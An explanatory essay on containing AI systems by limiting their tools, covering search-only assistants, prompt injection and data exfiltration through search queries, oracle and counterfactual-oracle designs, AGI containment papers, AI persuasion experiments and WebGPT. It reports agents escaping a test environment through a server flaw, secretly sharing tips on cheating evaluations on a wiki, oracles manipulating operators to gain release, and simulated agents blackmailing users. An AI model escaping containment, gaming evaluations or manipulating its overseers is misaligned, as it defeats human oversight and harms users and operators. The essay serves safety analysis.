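# Limiting a Model's Actions to Search and Ending the Conversation as a Containment Strategy

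## What limiting a model's actions does and leaves undone

Limiting a model's actions is a way to contain an AI system that people already use. The operator (the company or developer that runs the model) chooses what the model can do besides write text, and leaves everything else disconnected. Containment means putting outside limits on what a model can affect, whatever its tendencies. It differs from alignment, which tries to give a model good tendencies, and many writers on AI safety recommend containment only as a supplement to alignment.

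A search-only assistant is a deployed model that can write to the user and has only two tools, one for searching the web and one for ending the conversation. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a research model that looked things up to answer questions, and Microsoft's Bing Chat (2023), which could search and end chats, both came close to this design. The question is whether these limits are enough to contain a misbehaving model, one that acts against the intentions of its operator or user because of its training or text it has read.

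### How a chat model comes to act

A language model on its own produces text. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in 2023, it noted that this text can contain useful instructions, but another process is needed to follow them. That process is ordinary software that scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format.

A tool is a function that this software lets the model call. OpenAI's guide for developers gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's program sends the model the question and a list of available tools, including a weather lookup that takes a location. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names the weather lookup and gives "Paris" as the location. The program runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model then writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris. A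 longer task repeats these steps many times, and a model that carries out multi-step tasks this way is an agent.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Web search works the same way, except that Anthropic's servers run the searches and may run several before the developer's program receives a reply. Ending a conversation can also work this way, with the model sending a request and the software closing the chat.

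A model cannot use a tool that nobody has connected. It may write a well-formed request to send an email, but a program with no email function has nothing to run. Sample code in OpenAI's guide raises an error for any unrecognized function name. This limit holds whatever the model's tendencies, unless the surrounding software has a flaw.

A deployed model's action space is everything it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, defines this space by the model's tools. For a search-only assistant, the definition also has to include text to the user, since that is most of what the assistant produces.

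The number of tools a model has is a poor measure of its action space. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through a code tool with the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool closes only one of these routes. The inputs each tool accepts also matter. A weather tool can restrict its temperature units to two values, but a search tool has to accept free text, and whatever the model writes there leaves the system.

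### The argument for limits

The case for a short list of tools runs in five steps:

1. To harm anything outside the conversation, a model needs a path from its output to the world.
2. Each tool is such a path, and software outside the model controls it.
3. Disconnecting the tool closes the path.
4. Closing it takes no knowledge of the model's goals. It works the same whether the model is sound, confused or hostile.
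5. An operator can therefore deploy a model with undiscovered flaws at less risk than the same model with more tools.

Step 4 is the strategy's main appeal, because developers have no dependable way to determine a model's goals from its internals. Stein's review of past incidents supports the earlier steps. Deployed agents have deleted production databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and in simulations misaligned agents have blackmailed their users. Each case required a tool that could do something irreversible, such as sending an email, executing code, or changing a database. According to Stein, the tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, and the tools determine whether it leads to a harmful act.

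*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives the example of an email assistant summarising a message, a task that doesn't require sending, forwarding or deleting anything. If the assistant has tools for those actions while it reads an attacker's email, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them. If the tools are removed, the model has no dangerous call to attempt.

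*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that training cannot ensure that a model uses its tools properly. An action oversteps when it exercises authority the user did not grant, but the text the model emits shows neither what authority the user granted nor where the instruction came from. The paper concludes that no amount of training on outputs can settle whether a given action is acceptable. In one of its examples, a model that its developers had trained to reject malicious instructions complied with 78% of requests to delete a user account as a "QA" demonstration, while the base model without that training refused. This is a position paper that interprets three earlier studies, which are not enough to show that training cannot work, but they still give reason not to rely on training alone.

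An operator can limit a model's tools so that it cannot exceed its permissions, whatever its reasons. This works if everything the connected tools can do together (*T*) falls within what the model is permitted to do (*A*). Search does not fully meet this condition. A user who asks for a hotel has permitted the assistant to look things up, but the search tool can also send the user's passport number outside the system, which the user did not permit. For a search-only assistant, then, *T* is small but still a little larger than *A*.

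Taking powerful tools away from a model helps more than telling it to choose less powerful ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 544 scenarios in which several tools could finish the job. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced how often models chose needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. For most models, though, the label alone mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed.

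Step 1 is the weak point in the argument, because some harms don't require tools. Li and Zhao distinguish these from harms that do. They note that defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing are harmful as text, no matter who asked for them, and that refusal is a sensible defence against them. Disconnecting tools does not prevent these harms.

### Five paths that remain

Suppose a user asks a search-only assistant which hotel in Lisbon to book from 14 to 18 March for a group that includes a father in a wheelchair. Earlier in the chat, the user pasted an airline confirmation containing a home address and a passport number.

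The most obvious way the assistant can still cause harm is through the text of its answers. It cannot book a room, but the user can, and will probably follow its advice. If it recommends a hotel with six steps at the door, the user pays for the wrong hotel and has a bad week. An answer could do more harm if it contained dangerous medical advice or a link to a fraudulent site. Stein concedes that misaligned agents with no tools for acting can still deceive their users.

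The requests an assistant sends in order to search can also have side effects, which are changes in the outside world from a request meant only to fetch information. Mozilla's *HTTP request methods* defines GET as the type of browser request that should only retrieve data, while POST submits something and often changes the server. An assistant restricted to GET requests can open the hotel's page but should not be able to fill in its booking form. However, Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that the site's own application has to honour the read-only rule and that the web server cannot enforce it. If a badly built hotel site confirms a reservation whenever someone opens a certain address, an assistant that only opens that address to read it will have made a booking.

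Even a site that obeys the rule can log what it receives. The search company can learn something about the family from a query for wheelchair-accessible hotels in Lisbon in mid-March. If the model requests a web address with the passport number added to the end, whoever runs the site receives that number. This is exfiltration, the transfer of private data out of the system to someone who should not have it. How much data a single query can carry depends on the design of the search tool. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's 2023 browsing plugin to GET requests and claimed only that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain classes of risk.

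Information also comes in through the pages the assistant reads. One of the Lisbon hotel reviews might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI reading it to recommend a particular hotel. Hiding instructions in a page or file for a model to read and follow is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a user is researching a vacation and a comment on a listing steers the assistant to the wrong listing or, worse, tries to steal credit card details. An incoming page does no harm by itself. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering to describe what an attacker needs, which are a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the Lisbon example, the review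 is the source, and the recommendation and the outgoing address are both possible sinks.

The assistant can also do harm through its power to end the conversation, though only in limited ways. It could end the conversation just before mentioning that the cheap rate is non-refundable, or keep it going with someone who is using it to harass hotel staff. Neither matters much for a travel question, but ending the conversation could hurt a user in distress much more.

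Memory is easy to overlook because it may not look like an action. If the software saves a note that the family prefers the hotel from the planted review, next year's conversation starts with the attacker's recommendation. A stored transcript has the same effect on another model that later reads it. Anthropic's documentation lists memory among the tools, alongside file editing and desktop control, so an assistant with memory is strictly speaking no longer search-only. Products advertise memory that carries over. In its ChatGPT release notes for October 2026, OpenAI describes an assistant reachable by text message that shares its memory and plugins with the ChatGPT app. An operator can prevent this carryover by wiping each session. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists session resets among the restrictions a developer can impose after release, along with limits on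 tools and autonomy.

### Which causes of misbehaviour the limit reaches

A model can do harm because of its own tendencies, because of a prompt injection, or because a user with bad intentions directs it. Removing a tool prevents the harms that require it, whatever the cause. For example, an assistant that cannot send email cannot send fraudulent email. The cause does matter for harms that are still possible with the model's remaining actions.

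Limiting a model's actions restricts what it can do but does not change its tendencies. A model that tends to deceive can still deceive the user.

Limiting a model to search and ending the conversation removes most of the actions a prompt injection could exploit, but the model can still encounter hostile pages through search. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which an email, disguised as a follow-up about restructuring, contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. The attack worked in half of the tests. A search-only assistant has no inbox to search, though it can still see whatever the user pasted into the chat. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and in most known cases safety training makes the model refuse. These are the company's own observations,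 and it published no counts. In a post on securing its Atlas browser, OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that target people and expects to be working on it for a long time.

Of the causes of harm, a tool limit does least about a user with bad intentions. It does stop the user from making the model take actions beyond search. Stein cites a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign that exploited general-purpose tools for running code, which a search-only assistant lacks. But such a user often wants only text, which the model can still produce. Preventing that harm depends on refusal and output filters, with ending the conversation as a last resort.

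### What would count as adequate

To be adequate, a limit on a model's actions must block the serious harms, keep working as models grow more capable, and stay in place. A deployment can meet one of these requirements without meeting another.

A harm is serious if it is hard to undo or spreads widely. Limiting an assistant to search protects well against some serious harms, such as deleted databases and unauthorised payments, but does little to stop the assistant from giving dangerous instructions. How well it protects private data depends on what information the search tool can send out.

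A more capable model can do more with the same tools. It can write more persuasive advice, hide more information in an ordinary-looking query, or find the rare site where opening an address triggers a purchase. On the other hand, OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. That would help against prompt injection, but not if the model's own tendencies are the problem.

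Whether these limits stay in place depends more on commercial pressures than on technical ones. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that directly change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't measure how often tools are called, and 90% of them are for software development, so the figures reflect programmers' agents more than chat assistants. Still, the trend is clear. O'Brien and colleagues add that restrictions become harder to impose once users depend on a feature. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products had been built on either. An operator can add a booking tool to a search-only assistant in an afternoon, but removing it a year later means breaking something that customers use.

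## Machines that only answer questions, and what answers alone can do

Long before companies sold chat assistants, writers on AI safety studied a stricter design than the search-only assistant, called an oracle, which can only answer questions. They wanted to know whether this limit would let people use a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, without losing control of it. Today's assistants are weaker and can also search, but the old arguments still apply because a model still produces text after an operator disconnects every tool.

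### What the oracle proposal restricted

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried in *Thinking inside the box* that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed goals. Getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, so they asked how much safety would come from restricting what the machine does.

They pictured an oracle running on an isolated computer. Its operators type questions and read replies on a text screen, and they can load large amounts of information through a one-way link, reset the machine, or change its code. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, mainly because people read what it writes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cite the earlier paper for the ways an oracle might get itself released. It could pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its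 operators, or give answers whose effects on the world eventually lead to its release.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds several restrictions. *From Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, lists oracles that know only one subject, oracles that reply only with yes, no or a probability, and oracles that refuse to answer when they predict the answer would be disastrous. Bostrom also suggests building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. The table gives the aim of each restriction and a remaining gap.

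| Restriction | Aim | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the computer | Stop direct action on the outside world | The operators can still act on what they read |
| Allow only a narrow text channel | Limit how much the oracle can convey | A short message can still persuade |
| Reset the machine | Erase plans and anything it has learned about its operators | Whatever works within one session |
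| Confine it to one subject | Keep it away from questions about people and power | Harmful uses of correct answers |
| Permit only yes, no or a probability | Remove manipulative wording | A false "yes" |
| Have it refuse disastrous answers | Block answers that are correct but dangerous | The operators must trust the oracle's own prediction |
| Compare several oracles | Expose a lie by one of them | All of them may share a fault |

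These measures are mostly what Bostrom calls capability control, which covers containment. His other family of methods, motivation selection, corresponds to alignment. According to a book summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, either kind has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too powerful to correct.

Bostrom regards capability control as temporary and auxiliary at best. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of the book's argument, uses the weakness of capability control as a premise in arguing that an AI's values need to be designed. For example, confining an oracle gives it no reason to tell the truth. It may even have a reason to lie in order to escape, because escaping would bring it more computing power and perhaps control over which questions it has to answer.

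An untrustworthy oracle is still useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The family looking for a hotel in Lisbon can phone the hotel and ask whether there are steps at the door. It would be much harder for them to check whether the assistant had left out a better hotel.

An honest oracle also gives its operator great power and little protection against using it foolishly. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI. The oracle would therefore be safe because it was restricted to answering questions, not because it lacked ability, and that restriction is easy to remove when an agent would be profitable.

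### Containers and what they cost

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats confinement as a computer security problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper describes a hypothetical laboratory where researchers test an AGI whose goals and abilities they do not yet understand. The researchers would test the system to find out whether it was dangerous, but the test itself might be unsafe.

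An AI could become a threat without being given a hostile goal. One example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. An AI that found these bugs could use them to raise its score beyond anything possible in normal play, then look for flaws in the software running the game. If it succeeded, it would be running code on an ordinary server, where it might discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

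In the threat model, an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property under test. It may also want to control the test environment, copy itself elsewhere and find security flaws that help it do so. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, add that assuming these goals may still give an upper bound on the difficulty of containment if the theory behind them is wrong.

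Cutting the internet connection solves only part of this problem. The 2016 paper says a container should also protect the logs from tampering, shut the system down when something looks wrong, let researchers repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware afterwards, and keep separate tests from communicating. Ordinary security software was inadequate. Babcock and colleagues examined major sandboxing products for the 2017 guidelines, and people had found critical flaws in every one of them within the previous two years.

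Stronger containment costs more, and the two papers sort measures by that cost:

- Light containment costs about as much as adopting a software library. Firewalls and virtual machines belong here.
- Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development. One example is a second layer of live supervision, which the developers test with drills.
- Heavy containment makes the system much less useful. An example is allowing only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffling them securely before anyone sees them.

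Heavy containment comes closest to a guarantee, but the 2017 guidelines predict that competing developers will reject it because anyone who used it would fall behind. They also warn that a working container can fail when a researcher breaks something essential to get around an inconvenient limit. Developers add tools to commercial assistants under much the same pressure, but the researcher is trying to finish an experiment.

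A search-only assistant falls well short of heavy containment. Leaving out a booking tool barely affects the developer, but it inconveniences every user who wanted a room booked. Web search also gives the assistant much of what the 2017 guidelines would withhold from a dangerous system, including books on psychology, negotiation and computer security. The guidelines class these as sensitive because they could help an AI manipulate people or break out. The 2016 paper goes further and says that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI should not hold two-way conversations at all, which would rule out a chat assistant.

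Neither paper proposes keeping a dangerous AGI in a container forever. Babcock and his coauthors call containment a tool for testing systems while researchers work on more robust forms of safety, such as teaching an AI what people value or getting it to accept correction. Bostrom takes a similar position.

### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the container is perfect and ask what could still go wrong. In their model, an oracle receives a question and chooses one answer from everything it could say. At least one answer would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. A sufficiently intelligent oracle that seeks reward will choose that answer.

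An operator could switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. Manipulating the reader would then bring it nothing, but neither would being helpful. The counterfactual oracle solves this by rewarding the machine only on the rare occasions when nobody reads what it wrote. It works as follows:

1. The operator asks for a quantity that someone can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
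2. The oracle writes its prediction.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, which means the system hides the prediction from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the system immediately shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the prediction.
5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. Nobody ever reads that prediction.

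The mathematics is short. Let *F* be the quantity in question and *o* the oracle's prediction. Let *I* equal 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the value it actually expects. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Whenever someone reads the answer, *I* is 0 and so is the reward, whatever the reader does next. Only the erased cases count. In those cases the prediction cannot affect *F*, because nobody has seen it, and the average squared error is

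(variance of *F*) + (average of *F* − *o*)²

The oracle cannot change the first term. It makes the second term zero by predicting the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the prediction. Escape brings no reward, so the oracle has no reason to seek it.

This also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for being right may phrase its answer to make it come true. Someone who asks about future dangers usually wants a warning that leads people to prevent them.

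Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unseen predictions but not for public ones, because it was predicting what would happen without its own influence. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have done better by predicting 10.5, which would have raised the company's profit to exactly 10.5 and so made the prediction correct.

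The design requires answers that can be scored automatically. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment without having seen the prediction. The Lisbon family's question, "Which hotel should we book?", is even harder to fit because it has no correct answer to look up later, and scoring any version of it would sometimes mean withholding the advice.

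The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on questions whose answers are erased, which might be one in a hundred. The operators also have to accept the loss of erased answers. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so users need not lose any real answers.

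A more basic limitation is that the argument applies only to a machine that seeks the reward its designers defined. Training a language model with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue only that reward. A misbehaving model may have acquired a different aim, in which case hiding some of its answers does not remove its reason to manipulate the people who read the rest. Most of the counterfactual oracle's safety comes from incentives, although it is often grouped with containment. In Bostrom's terms, it relies on motivation selection even though it can only answer questions.

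Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies less on incentives. Its operators allow only answers from a list they believe to be safe, or only messages too short to be dangerous. People do read these answers, so a prediction can still make itself true. The oracle's objective must also cover only its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers, as could several oracles working together. Even if one five-bit answer is safe, two may not be, because together they can specify any of 1,024 messages. A single sentence from a chat assistant carries far more than ten bits.

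### When an answer changes what people do

The main objection to oracles is that answering is a way of acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked in *Dreams of Friendliness* whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users do. If it ignores the consequences, it may hand over a dangerous plan without a warning. If it considers them, it is choosing what people will do next, so its users need it to have good values.

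Yudkowsky also tested this in his "AI box" games, in which he played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper. He talked some gatekeepers into letting him out even though they had a financial incentive to refuse, and others later repeated the result. The games are weak evidence because there were few of them, Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, and the players knew that nothing real would escape. They do show that knowing about the danger was not always enough to resist.

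There is now much better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI can persuade people through text more effectively than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

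In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, then rated the position again. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI or human persuader, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information.

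The human opponents ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people in an earlier persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of the debaters returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

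| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last column understates the change in the debaters' gap. The 4.1 comes from a comparison within the second experiment, and on the same basis the gap before coaching was 6.0. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

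The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the most anyone could give was £1.

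Most of the change in opinion faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations.

The most useful result for containment is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. An AI limited this way is a looser version of the low-bandwidth oracle, but it would still be usable, unlike a yes-or-no machine.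 However, the limit only brought the AI down to the level of a very good human persuader, so its answers could still do harm.

People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This is a problem for any plan that relies on users to catch a deceptive assistant, particularly when it makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, because few users would check them all.

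The experiments provide much less evidence about a model pursuing its own aims. The researchers gave each AI its goal and told it how to persuade, so the results measure ability but don't show whether a model would try to manipulate anyone without such an instruction. The setup is closer to prompt injection, although these models had no reason to distrust the instruction.

The situation also differed in that participants were strangers to their partners, had agreed to take part in paid surveys and had little at stake. An operator trained to guard a dangerous system might be harder to persuade than someone discussing British policy. But a misbehaving assistant could return to the same subject over many conversations with a user who had come to trust it, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect. An assistant also does not always have to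 overcome resistance. The family in Lisbon asked for a recommendation, so a bad one could succeed without any persuasive skill.

Conversation with a chatbot may do much more serious harm than changing someone's opinion. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent users hostile messages, and families have since sued other chatbot companies over deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI's companion chatbots, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that her 14-year-old son's long involvement with one of the chatbots contributed to his suicide. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and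 given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. As of January 2026, no court had ruled on whether the conversations caused either death. Neither family's case depends on a chatbot having acted on an outside system, so if the allegations are true, removing tools would not have prevented the harm.

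## WebGPT and the argument over live web access (2021)

WebGPT was an early test of giving a question-answering model, the kind of system the oracle proposals would have isolated, access to the live web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to research questions in a text-only browser. The model had about ten commands, only two of which reached the outside world. In the debate that followed, people disagreed about whether limits on web access provide enough safety to justify their drawbacks, though nobody thought this particular model was dangerous.

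### The text browser

At each step, the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of its past actions. The model replied with one command. The software carried it out, wrote a new summary and started the model afresh, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

| Command | What the software did |
|---|---|
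| Search | Sent the model's query to Microsoft's Bing and showed the results |
| Clicked on link | Opened the page behind a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumped to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saved a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scrolled up, Scrolled down, Top, Back | Moved around the page or returned to the previous one |
| End: Answer | Stopped browsing and moved on to writing the answer |
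| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stopped browsing and skipped the answer |

The software ignored anything else the model wrote but still counted it as one of the model's actions. If the model had asked to fill in a form, nothing would have happened.

A browsing session ended when the model issued an End command, reached its action limit (100 in the main evaluations), or reached the maximum total length of saved quotes. If the model had saved at least one quote and had not chosen to skip the answer, the software showed it the question and the quotes, and it wrote the answer from those.

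The model also could not type a web address. It chose by number from the links already on the page. An assistant built this way could not leak the Lisbon family's passport number by adding it to the end of an address, but it could still put the passport number in a search query, because queries were free text.

Facebook AI Research had published a narrower system about six months earlier. Its model wrote a search query and received a set of documents to read, but it could not click on anything. Much of the argument about WebGPT concerns what the added ability to follow links allowed.

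### From a question to an answer

The paper shows how WebGPT answered a randomly chosen question from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The question was why people decided that certain words were "bad" and should not be used in social settings. The paper includes the passages the model saved and its final answer, but not its search terms.

1. The model started with the question and used the browser to search for relevant pages.
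2. On a Vermont Public Radio page called "Why Are Some Words 'Bad'?", it saved three passages. One only introduced a guest, a cognitive scientist. Another explained that each word has its own history and that families and cultures differ. The last described common types of bad words, such as slurs and words for bathroom functions.
3. It saved one more passage from the University of Virginia's news site and another from Babbel, a language-learning company.
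4. Browsing ended, and the software gave the model the question and the five passages.
5. The model wrote that there was no single answer, then described the different histories and the common types. It cited only two of the five passages, both from the radio page.

A second model, called a reward model, scored 64 attempts at an answer, and the highest-scoring one was published. OpenAI had trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to the same question. The browsing model had learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

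OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This helped a little, but added almost nothing when the reward model was used to pick the best of many attempts. The best version of WebGPT therefore used imitation and selection without reinforcement learning.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top Reddit answer 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. Models have since become far more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

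### Why OpenAI rated the risk very low

WebGPT had access to the live web during both training and use, and the paper discusses the risks. It gives the example of a model that can fill in forms, which could edit a Wikipedia article to say what it needed and then quote the article as a reliable-looking reference.

The model could learn this trick without a human demonstrating it. During reinforcement learning, the model tries many things, and the reward model scores the resulting answers. An answer with a convincing reference scores well regardless of who wrote the reference. If the model happened to use the trick once, training would probably make it more common.

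Nakano and colleagues rated the risk of WebGPT exploiting real-world side effects as very low, for two reasons. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit Wikipedia. It also seemed far too weak to turn that limited access into something broader. They accepted that a sufficiently capable system could do so, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*.

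The WebGPT announcement relied more on the second reason. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that following links "can have side-effects", but thought, based on its experience with GPT-3, that the model was nowhere near capable of exploiting them dangerously. That was probably a sound judgement in 2021, but it means the design was safe partly because the model was weak, and OpenAI was working to make its models more capable.

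The paper recognises this problem and argues that as models become more capable, developers should face a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training. It suggests tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. For example, a researcher could give the model access to an editable page and watch whether it changes the page to support an answer. The paper does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who should judge it, so a developer could accept the principle and still connect a much stronger model to the web after a few informal checks.

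Without access to forms, WebGPT could not forge a Wikipedia article to cite, but it could still cherry-pick sources, which is simpler and misleads readers in much the same way. The WebGPT paper warns that its training method rewards models for picking sources that human evaluators will find persuasive, even when those sources misrepresent the evidence. It reports early signs of this, such as WebGPT accepting the assumptions built into a question. Citations can also make a wrong answer look more authoritative.

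### When following a link changes something

Opening a link sends a GET request, and a badly built site may change something in response, as with the accidental hotel booking. Some ordinary browsers used to trigger such changes by loading links in advance so that pages would appear faster if the user clicked. In a 2021 discussion of WebGPT, one commenter recalled that this had logged users out of sites, deleted their files and banned other people from forums. It happened often enough to be one reason browsers stopped loading links so aggressively. The browsers had no goals, so a model would not need bad intentions to cause the same damage.

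WebGPT was less exposed than those browsers. Deleting a file or banning a forum member usually requires being signed in, and the paper describes a simple script that fetched pages, with no mention of user accounts. The main danger was therefore sites that let anyone make changes without signing in, such as open wikis and online polls. Repeated attempts added to the exposure. With 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each, a single question could produce as many as 6,400 commands, although many of them only scrolled or saved quotes.

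The danger became real in 2026, when OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki, for about two months. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they used it to share tips on cheating in tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's test environment relied on the assumption that GET requests cannot change data. But the wiki appears to run on UseMod, a program more than 23 years old that lets GET requests change data.

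This was close to the paper's Wikipedia example, since in both cases a model writes on a public wiki to get a better score than it has earned. But the real agents left messages for one another and did not need to forge a reference.

WebGPT's rules would probably have prevented this misuse. Posting a message through a GET request normally means putting the message in the web address, and a model that can only choose from existing links cannot write that address. Allowing only GET requests, as OpenAI did again with ChatGPT's 2023 browser, is a weaker restriction if the model can also write its own addresses.

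### Hilton's case against moderate limits

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, defended this kind of research in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* against the concern that WebGPT might encourage other researchers to let models act in the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak.

Hilton mainly argues that more capable models need less access to cause harm. A weak model might need control of a computer to do damage, while a much stronger one might need only a search box. He concluded that only heavy restrictions would make models meaningfully safer, and that the burden on research would be hard to justify.

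The argument is easier to assess with a little notation. Let *a*(*c*) be the least access that a model with capability *c* needs to cause serious harm. Hilton's premise is that *a*(*c*) falls as *c* rises. If an operator allows a fixed amount of access *r*, the limit works only while

*r* < *a*(*c*)

As models improve, *a*(*c*) eventually drops to *r* and the limit stops working. A tighter limit has a smaller *r*, so it lasts longer. This supports Hilton's view that a moderate limit will fail sooner, but even a limit that fails after two years provides protection until then. Its value depends on what developers do with that time and whether they tighten the limit before it fails.

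The Hugging Face incident supports his premise, because the agents got around a narrow limit on internet access. They could reach a server called Artifactory, which had internet access only for downloading and installing software packages. OpenAI found that they used a security flaw to make the server send any internet request they wanted. They then shared the method with other agents, which also used it.

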